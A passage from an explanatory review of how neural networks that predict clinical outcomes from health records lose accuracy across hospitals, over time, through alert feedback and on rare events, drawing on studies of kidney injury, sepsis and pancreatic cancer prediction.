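| Stage 3 or worse | 0.834 | 0.798 | 0.872 |
| Dialysis | 0.950 | 0.956 | 0.935 |

In the first row, the model scored higher in Michigan than where it was trained, but its score fell by 0.12 for stage 2 or worse, which matters more to patients than a slight rise in creatinine. It also overestimated the risk in Michigan at every stage, especially for women. Part of the good result in the first row may come from the illness codes that Cao took from the current stay, which can include diagnoses made after the prediction.

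The predictions were worse for women mainly in severe cases. For any kidney injury, the AUROCs for women and men in Michigan differed by at most 0.01. For stage 3 or worse, the AUROC was 0.76 for women and 0.83 for men. The gap was wider among veterans, at 0.71 for women and 0.84 for men, but that comparison is uncertain because only 94 women in the whole veterans' dataset reached stage 3 during their stay, so the test set probably contained about 20 of them.

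The researchers updated the model by adding 10 decision trees to the original 160, which cut the gap in Michigan to 0.03. But when they tested the updated model on the veterans, the gap there grew slightly. They also selected Michigan women who resembled the female veterans in age, race and two chronic illnesses. The model worked about as well for these women as for other Michigan women, so these characteristics don't explain the poor results among female veterans. Cao suspects that the veterans' hospitals treat or monitor women differently, although the difference could also be partly chance because there were so few severe cases.

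In the University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works*, Cao calls the update a workaround for hospitals that lack the time, money or expertise for the ideal solution. The update still used about 66,000 Michigan hospital stays, half to train the extra trees and half to decide when to stop adding them. Few small hospitals have that many. The comparison also didn't include a model trained only on Michigan patients, so it doesn't show how much the veterans' data contributed.

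### A 2026 test at three hospitals

In *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* (May 2026), Lee, Yoon and colleagues trained a recurrent network (an LSTM with attention), two other deep networks and two simpler models at Ilsan Hospital in South Korea. They then applied all five unchanged at a second Korean hospital, in Chuncheon, and to intensive-care patients in MIMIC-IV. Each model had three versions, which used data ending at the onset of kidney injury, 48 hours before it or 72 hours before it.

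| Model and lead time | Ilsan (training hospital) | Chuncheon | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, at onset | 0.950 | 0.864 | 0.956 |
| LSTM, 48 hours | 0.926 | 0.761 | 0.851 |
| LSTM, 72 hours | 0.928 | 0.631 | 0.599 |
| Transformer, at onset | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.962 |
| Transformer, 72 hours | 0.901 | 0.776 | 0.713 |
| XGBoost, at onset | 0.899 | 0.824 | 0.686 |
| XGBoost, 72 hours | 0.867 | 0.799 | 0.673 |

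At Ilsan, where it was trained, the LSTM seemed to predict kidney injury almost as well three days ahead as at onset, but elsewhere its three-day forecasts were not much better than guessing. Testing it only at Ilsan would not have revealed this. The versions that worked best elsewhere used data right up to onset, so they were closer to recognising kidney injury than to forecasting it.

The results only partly support Lee and colleagues' conclusion that deep networks transfer better than simpler models. At onset in MIMIC-IV, all three deep networks scored above 0.95, while XGBoost scored 0.69. But for three-day forecasts in Chuncheon, XGBoost (0.799) and logistic regression (0.779) beat every deep network.

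The way the researchers chose patients may also have raised the MIMIC-IV scores. Patients with kidney injury had to have stayed at least 96 hours, and the others only 24. The typical stay in the MIMIC-IV group was 1.6 days, so a network could sort many patients into the right group by the length of their records. It is unclear whether the networks did this, but a hospital could not rely on it because nobody knows in advance how long a patient will stay.

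Each model kept the alarm threshold chosen at Ilsan. At onset, the LSTM's PPV fell from 48% at Ilsan to 32% in Chuncheon and 29% in MIMIC-IV. Kidney injury was almost as common in Chuncheon as at Ilsan (10.7% and 11.4%), so the drop came from worse predictions. In MIMIC-IV, the LSTM caught more cases than at Ilsan with nearly the same specificity, but only 4.9% of the patients had kidney injury, so false alarms made up a larger share of its alarms. The 72-hour version raised an alarm for 88% of the MIMIC-IV patients who never developed kidney injury.

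Recalibrating the probabilities at each hospital reduced the deep networks' Brier scores by 76% to 94%. The recalibration used isotonic regression, which replaces each prediction with an observed rate but never reverses the order of two patients, so it can't correct the LSTM's poor three-day rankings.

### How large is the loss?

Some studies have found that these networks perform almost as well at other hospitals. Rasmy and colleagues (2018), in *A study of generalizability of recurrent neural network-based predictive models for heart failure onset risk*, tested RETAIN on records from nearly 400 American hospitals. When they trained it at one hospital and applied it at others, its AUROC fell by only about 3.6%. Rasmy and colleagues later trained CovRNN, a recurrent network for COVID-19 patients, on data from 87 American health systems. Its AUROC for predicting death in the hospital was 0.93,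 and it stayed above 0.9 on a separate American collection of records.

Simpler models can also work well in other hospitals. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2020), in *Internal and External Validation of a Machine Learning Risk Score*, studied about 500,000 admissions at six hospitals in three health systems. Their kidney-injury score ranked patients by risk about as well at the other hospitals as at the one where they developed it.

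Losses tend to be larger when a model is used in another country. *Predicting sepsis using deep learning across international sites* (Moor and colleagues, 2023) used intensive-care data from the United States, the Netherlands and Switzerland. Its attention-based network had an average AUROC of 0.85 on databases it had trained on and 0.76 on others. But a more distant hospital doesn't always mean a larger loss. *Artificial intelligence for precision nephrology* (October 2026) describes a kidney-injury model with an AUROC of 0.884 across 145 intensive-care units in the United States, the Netherlands and Italy. In Lee and colleagues' study, the LSTM at onset did worse at the other Korean hospital than in Boston.

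AUROC typically seems to fall by about 0.03 to 0.05 when a model moves to another hospital in the same country and predicts only a short time ahead. Drops of 0.1 or more are common for more difficult transfers between hospitals and for longer forecasts. These ranges are rough because the studies differ in almost every other respect. *Characterization of Risk Prediction Models for Acute Kidney Injury* pooled results from 150 models and 14.4 million people and found large variation in accuracy that only geographical region could explain.

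### Pooling hospitals and tuning locally

One remedy is to train the network on data from several hospitals, so that it is less likely to rely on the practices of one. Rockenschaub and colleagues tested this for predicting death, kidney injury and sepsis in *The Impact of Multi-Institution Datasets on the Generalizability of Machine Learning Prediction Models in the ICU*. Models trained on one intensive-care dataset lost up to 0.20 in AUROC on another. Training on more than one dataset reduced this drop, and the resulting models performed roughly as well as the best model trained on a single dataset. Training methods meant to improve transfer made no noticeable difference.

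That result is useful because a hospital choosing among single-dataset models can't know beforehand which will suit its patients. Cao also found that models trained with data from many centres predicted kidney injury after heart surgery better than those trained at one. Privacy rules often prevent hospitals from sharing records, so Cao tried a form of federated learning, in which hospitals share what their models have learned but keep patient data on site. It did about as well as pooling the records.

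A model trained on pooled data from many hospitals can still work better in some of them than in others. Cao and colleagues trained their model on data from 118 veterans' hospitals, and its AUROC for any kidney injury ranged from 0.62 to 0.99 across them. Some of that spread is chance, because the average hospital had fewer than 500 test patients, but a model can still barely work in some hospitals without this showing in its national average.

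Local tuning has worked better in the studies that tried it, but it needs local patients whose outcomes are already known. A hospital with few cases may have to recalibrate the model instead, which requires estimating far fewer numbers than retraining a network. Tuning also creates a different model at each hospital. The model that Cao and colleagues updated improved at most tasks in Michigan but got worse at predicting dialysis there and slightly worse for veterans, so each hospital would have to test its own version on patients it had not used for tuning.

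## What happens when medical practice changes?

A network can also fail in the hospital where it was trained, because its weights stay fixed after training while patients, drugs, software and definitions change. Researchers call these changes temporal shift when they make past data a poor guide to present patients.

### Patients, records, treatments and definitions

In spring 2020, intensive-care units filled with COVID-19 patients, and hospitals postponed routine operations. A network that learned from 2019 data was trained on no examples of this mix of patients or of COVID-19 itself.

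Hospitals can change how they record data even when their patients stay the same. American hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 diagnosis codes on 1 October 2015. A hospital that buys new record software may also store heart rate under a different label, and a network set up to read the old label then receives no heart rate data.

A new use for a drug can change what its code implies about a patient. Doctors once prescribed SGLT2 inhibitors only for diabetes, but in the early 2020s these drugs also became standard for heart failure. An SGLT2 inhibitor in an older record therefore shows that the patient has diabetes, whereas a patient taking one in a newer record may have heart failure without diabetes.

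Even the definition of the outcome that a network predicts can change. Until 2016, sepsis was usually defined as a suspected infection with at least two signs of inflammation, such as fever and a fast heart rate. An international panel then restricted the term to infections that impair organ function. A network that predicted sepsis perfectly under the old definition would raise false alarms under the new one.

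*Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data* (Li, Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes changes in the inputs (covariate shift), in how common the outcome is (prior probability shift) and in the relation between the two (concept shift). The pandemic caused all three. The type of shift affects the repair, because recalibration can correct for a changed event rate but cannot update the relation a network has learned between a drug and the outcome.

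### Why predictions of clinicians' decisions are most exposed

A new guideline changes the correct answer for a network that predicts doctors' orders, whereas a network that predicts deaths is still predicting the same outcome, even if it becomes rarer. Suppose doctors switch from drug A to drug B for some disease. A network trained before the switch still ranks A first, so its recall falls for these patients even though the patients haven't changed.

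A network with one output per drug, like that of Rough and colleagues, cannot suggest a newly approved drug until someone adds an output for it and retrains the network.

An alert for unusual orders would make this worse by flagging every order for B, which would discourage doctors from prescribing the better treatment. Retraining the model would fix the alert only after enough doctors had prescribed B despite the warnings.

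### Why most studies cannot see the problem

Researchers usually assign patients to the training and test groups at random. If the records run from 2012 to 2016, the network learns from patients treated in 2016 and is then tested on patients from 2013. This measures how well the network predicts for other patients from the same years, but a hospital can only use the network on later patients.

Many researchers cannot train a model on earlier patients and test it on later ones, because the dates in their data have been altered. In MIMIC-III, each patient's dates are shifted by a different random offset to somewhere between 2100 and 2200, so researchers cannot tell which of two patients was treated first. In the data that Rough and colleagues used, each patient's dates had been shifted by a random number of days, up to a year. They assigned patients to the training, validation and test groups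 without regard to calendar time, so their recall of 55% does not measure how well the model would perform the following year. MIMIC-IV provides three-year date ranges, which allow a coarse test of performance on later patients.

Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, measured how much a random split can overstate a model's performance. They obtained the true year of each MIMIC-III stay under a special agreement and predicted death in intensive care from the first 24 hours of data. With a random split, a random forest had an AUROC of 0.82. When they trained it on all the years before each test year, as a hospital would have to, its AUROC averaged 0.76.

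### A new record system in Boston

Most of that loss came from one event in 2008, when the Boston hospital replaced its intensive-care record system, CareVue, with MetaVision. The item number for heart rate, for example, changed from 211 to 220045. The inputs a model had learned to use were now empty, and the new ones had not been in its training data.

Nestor and colleagues tested four kinds of model on 21,877 stays, retraining each one every year on all earlier data. They did this once with the 181 raw items and once after grouping the items by hand into 68 clinical concepts. For example, they combined the heart-rate items from both systems into one input, and glucose measurements from a finger prick, serum and whole blood into another. The table shows the average AUROC from 2003 onward and the largest drop from the first test year.

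| Model | Average, raw items | Average, concepts | Largest drop, raw items | Largest drop, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Grouping helped every model and mattered more than the choice of model. Recurrence did not protect against the drop in performance. With the grouped inputs, both recurrent networks scored below logistic regression on average, and the LSTM still had the largest drop. With the raw items, GRU-D began to recover once it had about two years of data from the new system, while most of the other models did not recover quickly. Nestor and colleagues suggest that GRU-D's explicit handling of missing values may be the reason.

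The grouping took expert work and fits only MIMIC, so another hospital would have to make its own. An automatic method that matched items by their descriptions helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat, but not the LSTM or the random forest.

### The switch to ICD-10

An official mapping between coding systems does not always prevent the damage. In *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023) used American insurance claims from people with coronary artery disease to predict heart failure and stroke. They converted all ICD-9 codes to ICD-10 with the government's conversion tables and kept only the first three characters, which indicate the broad category.

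A neural network trained on data up to the end of 2013 lost accuracy gradually, then sharply between October and December 2015, just after US hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 diagnosis codes. ICD-10 has about five times as many codes. About 27% of the old codes have no simple equivalent and 3% have none at all, and the frequency of some categories roughly doubled after the switch. The sharp drop was probably due to the new codes, since patients are unlikely to have changed that much in three months.

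A GRU trained on records from before the switch predicted heart failure a year ahead with an AUPRC of 0.578 on patients from 2016 onward. Because these patients were selected so that half developed heart failure, guessing would have scored about 0.5.

### Slow changes usually reach the probabilities first

When recording practices don't change suddenly, a model's ranking of patients by risk tends to hold up better than its calibration. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) describes two long-running examples. In one, *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis, Lasko and colleagues trained several kinds of model, including neural networks, on patients admitted to American veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested them on admissions up to 2012. The AUROC stayed around 0.75, but kidney injury fell from 7.7% of admissions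 to 6.2%, and every model increasingly overestimated the risk.

The other example is EuroSCORE, a simple score for the risk of dying after heart surgery, tested on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland. In 2001, the score predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By 2011, the average prediction had risen to 7.6%, while deaths had fallen to 2.8%. Surgeons were probably operating on patients whose records showed higher risk and getting better results.

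Li and colleagues found losses of both kinds in English records. They trained models to predict the five-year risk of heart failure, stroke and coronary heart disease in patients followed from 2000 or earlier, then tested them on patients followed from later years, up to 2010. The models included BEHRT, a transformer that reads the whole coded history, and established scores such as QRISK3, which uses a short list of risk factors. Every model's AUROC fell as the gap between training and test years grew. BEHRT's AUROC fell more than those of the established scores, but BEHRT still ranked patients best in every year.

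Calibration worsened most for heart failure, the only one of the three diseases whose frequency changed substantially. Most risk factors had hardly changed, apart from blood pressure and smoking. Li and colleagues therefore suspect that the relation between risk factors and disease had changed too.

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (July 2026) tracked four systems in daily use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. System A predicts transfer to intensive care, B predicts sepsis, C supports a diagnosis in outpatient clinics and D predicts outcomes from scans. Kopanitsa does not specify what kind of model each system uses.

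| System | AUROC before use | First six months | Later | Calibration slope before use | First six months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

In systems A and B, the calibration slope dropped well below 1 within six months, while the AUROC barely changed. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have thought both systems were fine. Only System D also became worse at ranking patients by risk early on. Some of the initial drop in all four systems may come from the move into daily use, where inputs arrive late or not at all, rather than from changes over time.

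Calibration drift doesn't always affect decisions. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) followed models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium in several hospitals. Their AUROCs were stable over the years. The calibration of the sepsis and delirium models shifted in some cases, but not enough to change their net benefit.

It is also unclear which kind of model keeps its calibration longest. In the veterans' data, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* reports less drift for neural networks and random forests than for regressions. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review by Alabi, Akinpeloye and colleagues (2025), describes a Japanese study of readmission that found nearly the opposite. In later years, logistic regression had a calibration slope near 1, while deep networks underestimated the risk of the patients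 most likely to be readmitted.

### When an alert prevents the event it predicts

A network in use also changes the data. Suppose that it sorts 1,000 patients into two groups and raises an alarm for the 200 at higher risk. If staff respond to the alarms, their treatment prevents half of the events in that group:

| | Patients | Events if nobody responds | Events if staff respond |
|---|---|---|---|
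| Alarm | 200 | 80 (40%) | 40 (20%) |
| No alarm | 800 | 20 (2.5%) | 20 (2.5%) |

Treatment guided by the network has prevented 40 events, but the network looks worse in the new data. Only 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 40% had the event. The network's PPV has halved, and its AUROC has fallen from 0.83 to 0.75. If treatment had prevented more events, the network would look even worse.

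Trying to correct the network's predictions can be dangerous. A network retrained on the new data predicts a 20% risk for these patients. If the alarm threshold is 30%, the alarms stop, staff no longer treat the patients early, and the number of events returns to 80. Recalibration has the same effect, because it lowers the prediction from 40% to 20% to match the recent outcomes.

*Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* (2021), a plan for updating a heart-attack decision aid called T-MACS, describes how doctors' use of the aid can make it perform worse. Using it changes both the mix of patients and the link between its inputs and the outcome.

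Feedback can also make a network look better than it is. If a network suggests a drug and busy doctors accept the suggestion, the next year's records contain more orders for that drug. The network's recall rises, and retraining on those records strengthens its tendency to suggest the drug, whether or not the drug helps patients.

The results from Kopanitsa's Systems A and B fit the first pattern. Staff acted on both systems' predictions, and both systems began to overestimate risk after they went into use. But the data feeds had also deteriorated, which would have the same effect, and the study cannot separate the two explanations.

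To correct for feedback, a hospital would need to record each alarm and what staff did about it, then estimate what the risk would have been without that response. This is the same problem as estimating a drug's effect from patient records, and the hospital cannot solve it with the data if staff treat every patient who triggers an alarm. Withholding the alarm from a few patients at random would let the hospital estimate the risk, but this is hard to justify if the alarm seems to work. Records from before the network was in use are free of feedback, but they become less representative of current practice over time.

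### Monitoring

The obvious way to monitor a network is to compare its predictions with what happened, but outcomes can take days to years to arrive. For Kopanitsa's System B, confirming a sepsis diagnosis took 3 to 14 days, and for System C the diagnosis took 2 to 8 weeks. Predictions of five-year heart risk can only be checked after five years.

A hospital can see problems with the inputs immediately. Kopanitsa measured how many expected inputs were missing at the time of each prediction and how late the data arrived. In Systems A and B, months with more missing inputs tended to have a lower calibration slope (standardised coefficients of −0.42 and −0.38). Changes in the patients' demographics were almost unrelated to the slope (−0.05 and −0.04). The evidence comes from only four systems, and some other factor could have worsened both the missing data and the calibration.

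Still, the check takes little effort and the mechanism is plausible. If a laboratory's computer link slows down, a network such as GRU-D receives the same input as if a doctor had seen no need for the test.

### Recalibration and retraining

Recalibration is suitable when an event slowly becomes more or less common, as kidney injuries did among the veterans. Alabi and colleagues suggest accepting a model only if its calibration slope is between 0.90 and 1.10. Systems A and B would have failed this test within their first six months.

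Davis and colleagues recommend updating a model when its performance starts to drift quickly, instead of only once or twice a year on a fixed schedule. A hospital that updated its model every September would have waited almost a year after the switch to ICD-10 before updating it again.

Developers can also build a long-term trend into the model, but they then have to assume it will continue. *An assessment of the potential miscalibration of cardiovascular disease risk predictions* (2020) found that including the long-term trend in cardiovascular disease in England substantially changed the predicted risks. The scores used in Britain left the trend out, so they may have led doctors to treat some patients unnecessarily.

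Retraining can restore a model's lost ability to rank patients by risk, which recalibration cannot do. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) tested this on MIMIC-IV in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, using neural networks without recurrence. Four hours after admission to intensive care, the networks predicted death, a long stay, the need for a ventilator and sepsis. The drop in AUROC was largest for sepsis, at 0.090 in 2017–2019 for a network trained on 2008–2010 data. The researchers used the 2016 definition of sepsis for all years, so the change in definition did not cause the drop. The switch to ICD-10 may have contributed, because the inputs included earlier diagnosis codes.

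They translated the results into 100 patients, of whom 11 develop sepsis, with an alarm at a risk of 10%:

| Training years | Test years | Sepsis cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

Seven more false alarms and one more missed case per 100 patients is a significant loss, though smaller than one might expect from the fall in AUROC. Adding training data from the years up to 2016 recovered part of this loss. The network trained on 2017–2019 data did best overall, but no hospital could have used it at the start of 2017 because its training data did not yet exist.

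This delay is much longer for slow outcomes. Li and colleagues also tested models that they updated every year. To predict five-year risk in 2005, these models could learn only from patients whose follow-up began before 2000, because the outcomes of later patients were not yet known. Yearly updating kept the AUROC within 2% but hardly improved calibration, probably in part because the five-year delay meant the updated models were still learning an old event rate.

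Nestor and colleagues retrained the Boston models every year, but most of those that used raw items still performed poorly after the change of system. Nearly all of the training data at that point still came from the old system.

### Preparing a network for change

Some methods try to make a network robust before medical practice changes. In one, a second network predicts which years a patient comes from, and the main network learns to represent patients in a way that makes this prediction difficult, much as CRN does with the treatment. This is meant to leave patterns that will also hold in the future. Another method gives extra weight to the years in which the network makes the most errors.

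Guo and colleagues tested five such methods on MIMIC-IV, and none was consistently better than ordinary training on the same years. For sepsis, hiding the years led to 28 false alarms per 100 patients instead of 29, with the same number of missed cases. That version was also trained on the inputs, but not the outcomes, of 1,500 patients from 2017–2019. These methods rely on whatever stayed the same across the training years, which may still change later.

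Lee and colleagues instead gave more weight to earlier patients whose codes resembled those recorded in the first three months after the switch to ICD-10. This raised the GRU's AUPRC for predicting heart failure a year ahead from 0.578 to 0.596, and the LSTM's from 0.573 to 0.587. The gains were similarly small for most of the other networks and prediction windows.

The most useful result may be that a GRU trained only on the three months after the switch had an AUROC of 0.58 for the same task, compared with 0.66 for one that used the reweighted old records. Old data are therefore still worth keeping after a coding change, although this comparison doesn't show whether the reweighting helped.

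Pretraining has the best results so far. In *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) trained a GRU and a transformer to predict the next day's codes in Stanford's records. They then froze each network and used its 800-number summary of a patient as the input to a logistic regression. They compared this with a logistic regression on counts of codes in several time windows. They trained both approaches on data from 2009–2012 and tested them on data up to August 2021.

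For admission to intensive care, AUROC had fallen by 2017–2021 by 8.0% for the count-based model and 3.3% for the transformer-based model. For long stays, the average losses were 4.5% and 1.3%. For readmission, the transformer-based model lost more than the count-based model, 7.3% compared with 4.4%. The GRU's results were similar to the transformer's. The last test period includes the first year and a half of the pandemic, but the researchers combined those months with the earlier ones from 2017 onward, so the effect of COVID-19 is not visible separately.

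The GRU generally did better when pretraining used fewer patients (the smallest set had 36,000), and the transformer did better as the number approached 1.8 million. The larger sets also included more recent years, which may explain some of the improvement with size.

The pretrained models' probabilities were sometimes better calibrated than the count-based model's and sometimes worse. In predicting long stays and deaths in 2017–2021, the pretrained transformer was less well calibrated than the same design trained directly on the task. A hospital that adopts a pretrained network may need to retrain it less often, but it would still have to check the probabilities against recent patients' outcomes.

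## Why are rare events so hard for them?

Rare events cause problems even when a hospital's patients and practices stay the same. If an outcome is rare, most of the network's alarms will be false, even if the network is good. A rare code in a patient's history causes a separate problem, because the network has seen too few patients with that code to learn what it implies.

### Why most alarms are false

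Suppose that a network catches 80% of events (its sensitivity) and correctly raises no alarm for 95% of the other patients (its specificity). The table applies these rates to 100,000 patients:

| Patients who have the event | Events caught | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40,000 | 2,500 | 94% |
| 10% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% |
| 1% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 0.5% | 400 | 4,975 | 7% |

The network performs equally well in every row, but when the event is rare, event-free patients greatly outnumber the others, so even if only 5% of them trigger an alarm, there are many false alarms. For half the alarms to be correct at an event rate of 0.5%, the specificity would have to be 99.6%.

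A PPV of 7% can still be useful. Patients with an alarm are about 15 times as likely to have the event as the average patient, which may justify a cheap, harmless check but not an operation.

The AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it compares patients who have the event with patients who don't, one pair at a time, regardless of how many there are of each. With the single threshold in the table, it is 0.875 in all four rows. Accuracy, the share of patients classified correctly, is even more misleading, because a model that never raises an alarm is 99.5% accurate when the event rate is 0.5%.

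The AUPRC does depend on the event rate. In *Prediction of Cardiac Arrest in the Emergency Department Based on Machine Learning*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2020) used an LSTM to predict cardiac arrest within 24 hours from a patient's last ten sets of vital signs. Only 0.5% of visits to their Korean emergency department led to an arrest. To make arrests more common, they also trained and tested versions of the model on data with many of the arrest-free visits removed.

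| Visits with a cardiac arrest | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (actual rate) | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| 1% | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| 5% | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.82 |

The AUROC rose only slightly, but the AUPRC nearly quintupled, mostly because the test data contained fewer patients who could cause false alarms. The F-scores and sensitivities that Hong and colleagues report imply a PPV of about 8% at the actual rate and 54% at the 10% rate. The abstract gives only the results for the 10% rate, which no emergency department would see.

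Models with similar AUROCs can also have very different AUPRCs. At the actual rate, a random forest had an AUROC of 0.94, about 0.03 higher than the LSTM's, but its AUPRC was 0.37, more than twice the LSTM's.

### Finding pancreatic cancer in a population

Doctors usually find pancreatic cancer too late to cure it, and scanning everyone would be too expensive and produce too many false positives. *A deep learning algorithm to predict risk of pancreatic cancer* (Placido, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether diagnosis codes could identify a small group worth scanning. It used the hospital histories of 6.2 million Danes, 23,985 of whom developed the cancer.

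In predicting cancer within three years, a GRU had an AUROC of 0.852 and a transformer 0.879. An ordinary neural network that ignored the order of the codes reached 0.845, only slightly below the GRU. The simplest model, which weighted each code separately, reached 0.807.

The differences were much larger among the patients at highest risk. The 0.1% of people whom the transformer ranked highest were 105 times as likely as average to develop the cancer, compared with 27 times for the ordinary network's top 0.1% and only twice for the simplest model's. A screening programme would scan only the people at the top of the list, so how well a model ranks everyone else hardly matters.

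Placido and colleagues estimated that about 320 of the 1,000 highest-ranked people over 50 would develop pancreatic cancer within a year, a PPV of 32%. But many of them already had codes such as jaundice or abdominal pain, which would make a doctor suspect the cancer anyway. When the researchers trained the model without codes from the last three months before diagnosis, the PPV fell to 7%, or 70 people in 1,000. They regard this as a conservative estimate of how many people such a programme would newly identify.

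The best Danish model in this more demanding test was the GRU, not the transformer. Its highest-ranked group had 59 times the average risk. Together with the PPV of 7%, this implies about 1,200 cancers per million people, of which the programme would catch roughly 6%. At that PPV, it would scan about 13 people without cancer for each person with it.

The researchers then applied the Danish transformer unchanged to American veterans, and its AUROC for cancer within three years fell from 0.879 to 0.710. Retraining it from scratch on veterans' records raised this to 0.775. The veterans' histories were shorter than the Danish ones, typically 12 years rather than 23, but contained more codes, typically 188 rather than 22, partly because American hospitals use codes for billing.

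Mistakes in the record can also easily outnumber real cases of a rare outcome. Suppose that 1,000 people in a million have a cancer, and that its code appears by mistake in the records of just 0.2% of the others. There would be about 2,000 false cases, twice the number of real ones. The veterans' records had an error of about this size. Only 32.4% of patients with a pancreatic cancer code were in the veterans' cancer registry, which trained staff check by hand. Some of the other codes came from visits to rule out the cancer. Placido and colleagues therefore counted only patients who appeared in both sources. At a hospital without such a registry, most of the cancer cases used to train the network would be people who never had the disease.

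### Codes the network has hardly seen

Choi and colleagues tested how *Doctor AI* handles common and rare codes by inventing two patients with 200 visits each. One had only the code for hypertension at every visit, and the other had only the code for Klinefelter's syndrome, in which a man is born with an extra X chromosome.

For the hypertension patient, the network's predictions quickly narrowed to a fairly specific set of next diagnoses. The top 30 included high blood lipids, chronic kidney disease, gout and obesity, all of which often accompany high blood pressure. For the Klinefelter's patient, the predictions stayed more spread out and were mostly codes common in everyone, such as vaccinations and check-ups. Fourteen of the 30 were also on the hypertension patient's list. The rest included several uncommon diseases with no obvious connection to the syndrome, such as tongue cancer, but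 not testicular dysfunction, the syndrome's main hormonal effect.

The test covers only two codes, and no real patient has 200 visits with the same single code. But the result fits how a network learns its embedding table. Training changes a code's row only through visits that contain the code:

```
change in a code's row = −step size × sum of error signals from visits with that code
```

If a code occurs in five training visits and the network goes through the data 20 times, the code's row receives at most 100 small adjustments. The row for a code that occurs in 100,000 visits can receive up to two million. The rare code's row therefore stays close to its random starting values, which contain no information about the disease. Larger adjustments would move the row further, but it would then mostly reflect the few patients who had the code, including their unrelated conditions.

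### Borrowing from related diagnoses

A doctor who has never seen a rare lung disease still knows something about lung diseases in general. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *GRAM*, gave a GRU similar background knowledge using a medical hierarchy that groups codes into broader and broader categories. Each category has its own row of numbers, and the network represents a code by a weighted average of its own row and those of the categories above it:

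```
final row for code i = sum over i and its categories j of  α_ij × e_j
α_ij = softmax over j of  u·tanh(W·[e_i, e_j] + b)
```

Here e_i and e_j are the separate rows for the code and its categories, and the weights α add up to 1. Training adjusts the rows and the numbers in u, W and b together. A category's row changes whenever any code below it occurs, so thousands of visits can shape it even if one of its codes occurs in only five.

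The weights GRAM learned for predicting heart failure mostly make sense. For hypertension, a very common code, nearly all the weight went to the code's own row. For a rare kind of collapsed lung with only five related codes, most of the weight went to the broadest category. A jaw-joint disorder was also rare, but it had 139 related codes, so its immediate category had plenty of data and received more weight.

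In the main test, the network predicted the diagnoses at the next admission for 7,499 patients in MIMIC-III. The table shows how often a diagnosis that occurred was among the 20 the network ranked most likely, with diagnoses sorted by how common they were in the training data.

| Diagnoses | GRU | GRU, every code replaced by its category | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest fifth | 4.5% | 5.8% | 6.7% |
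| Second-rarest fifth | 7.3% | 13.3% | 17.9% |
| Middle fifth | 18.0% | 24.6% | 26.4% |
| Second most common fifth | 23.7% | 26.7% | 24.9% |
| Most common fifth | 62.4% | 63.9% | 62.7% |

GRAM correctly predicted more than twice as many diagnoses as the ordinary GRU in the second-rarest fifth of diagnoses, but it still missed over 93% of those in the rarest fifth. On Californian primary-care records, where the researchers counted only the top five predictions, GRAM correctly predicted 1.5% of the rarest fifth and the GRU 0.8%.

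Replacing every code with the category above it achieved over half of GRAM's gain for the second-rarest fifth of diagnoses, and did slightly better than GRAM on common ones. Replacing only the rare codes did not help, probably because the common codes then kept their own rows and the category's row was trained on the rare codes alone. The hierarchy also has to be medically correct. Assigning categories at random gave worse results than using no hierarchy in four of the five groups, and nearly the same results in the other.

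GRAM also needed less data to predict heart failure. With 30% of the training data and random starting rows, it had an AUROC of 0.834, compared with 0.831 for the ordinary GRU trained on all of the data. GRAM still came first for drugs on MIMIC-III in the 2026 comparison by Rayas and colleagues.

### Rebalancing the training data

Researchers often try to deal with rare outcomes by making them more common in the training data. Oversampling repeats patients who had the event, and undersampling discards most of those who didn't. SMOTE creates artificial patients by blending the data of similar patients who had the event. Class weights multiply the error on each event without changing the data, so an event with a weight of 99 counts as much as 99 non-events.

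Balancing the training data is useful for neural networks because these networks learn from small batches of patients. If 0.1% of patients have the event, about nine in ten batches of 100 contain no event at all. Placido and colleagues therefore gave each batch roughly equal numbers of histories with and without cancer.

The drawback is that the network learns an event rate of 50%, which makes its predicted risks far too high for real patients. If the rebalancing changed only the event rate, a simple formula can correct this:

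```
true odds = model odds × (real event odds ÷ training event odds)
```

The odds are the probability of the event divided by the probability of no event. After balanced training, the training odds are 1. At a real event rate of 1%, the real odds are 1 to 99, so the correction divides the model's odds by 99:

| Network's prediction | Model odds | Corrected odds | Corrected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
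| 10% | 0.11 | 0.0011 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.0101 | 1% |
| 90% | 9 | 0.0909 | 8.3% |
| 99% | 99 | 1 | 50% |

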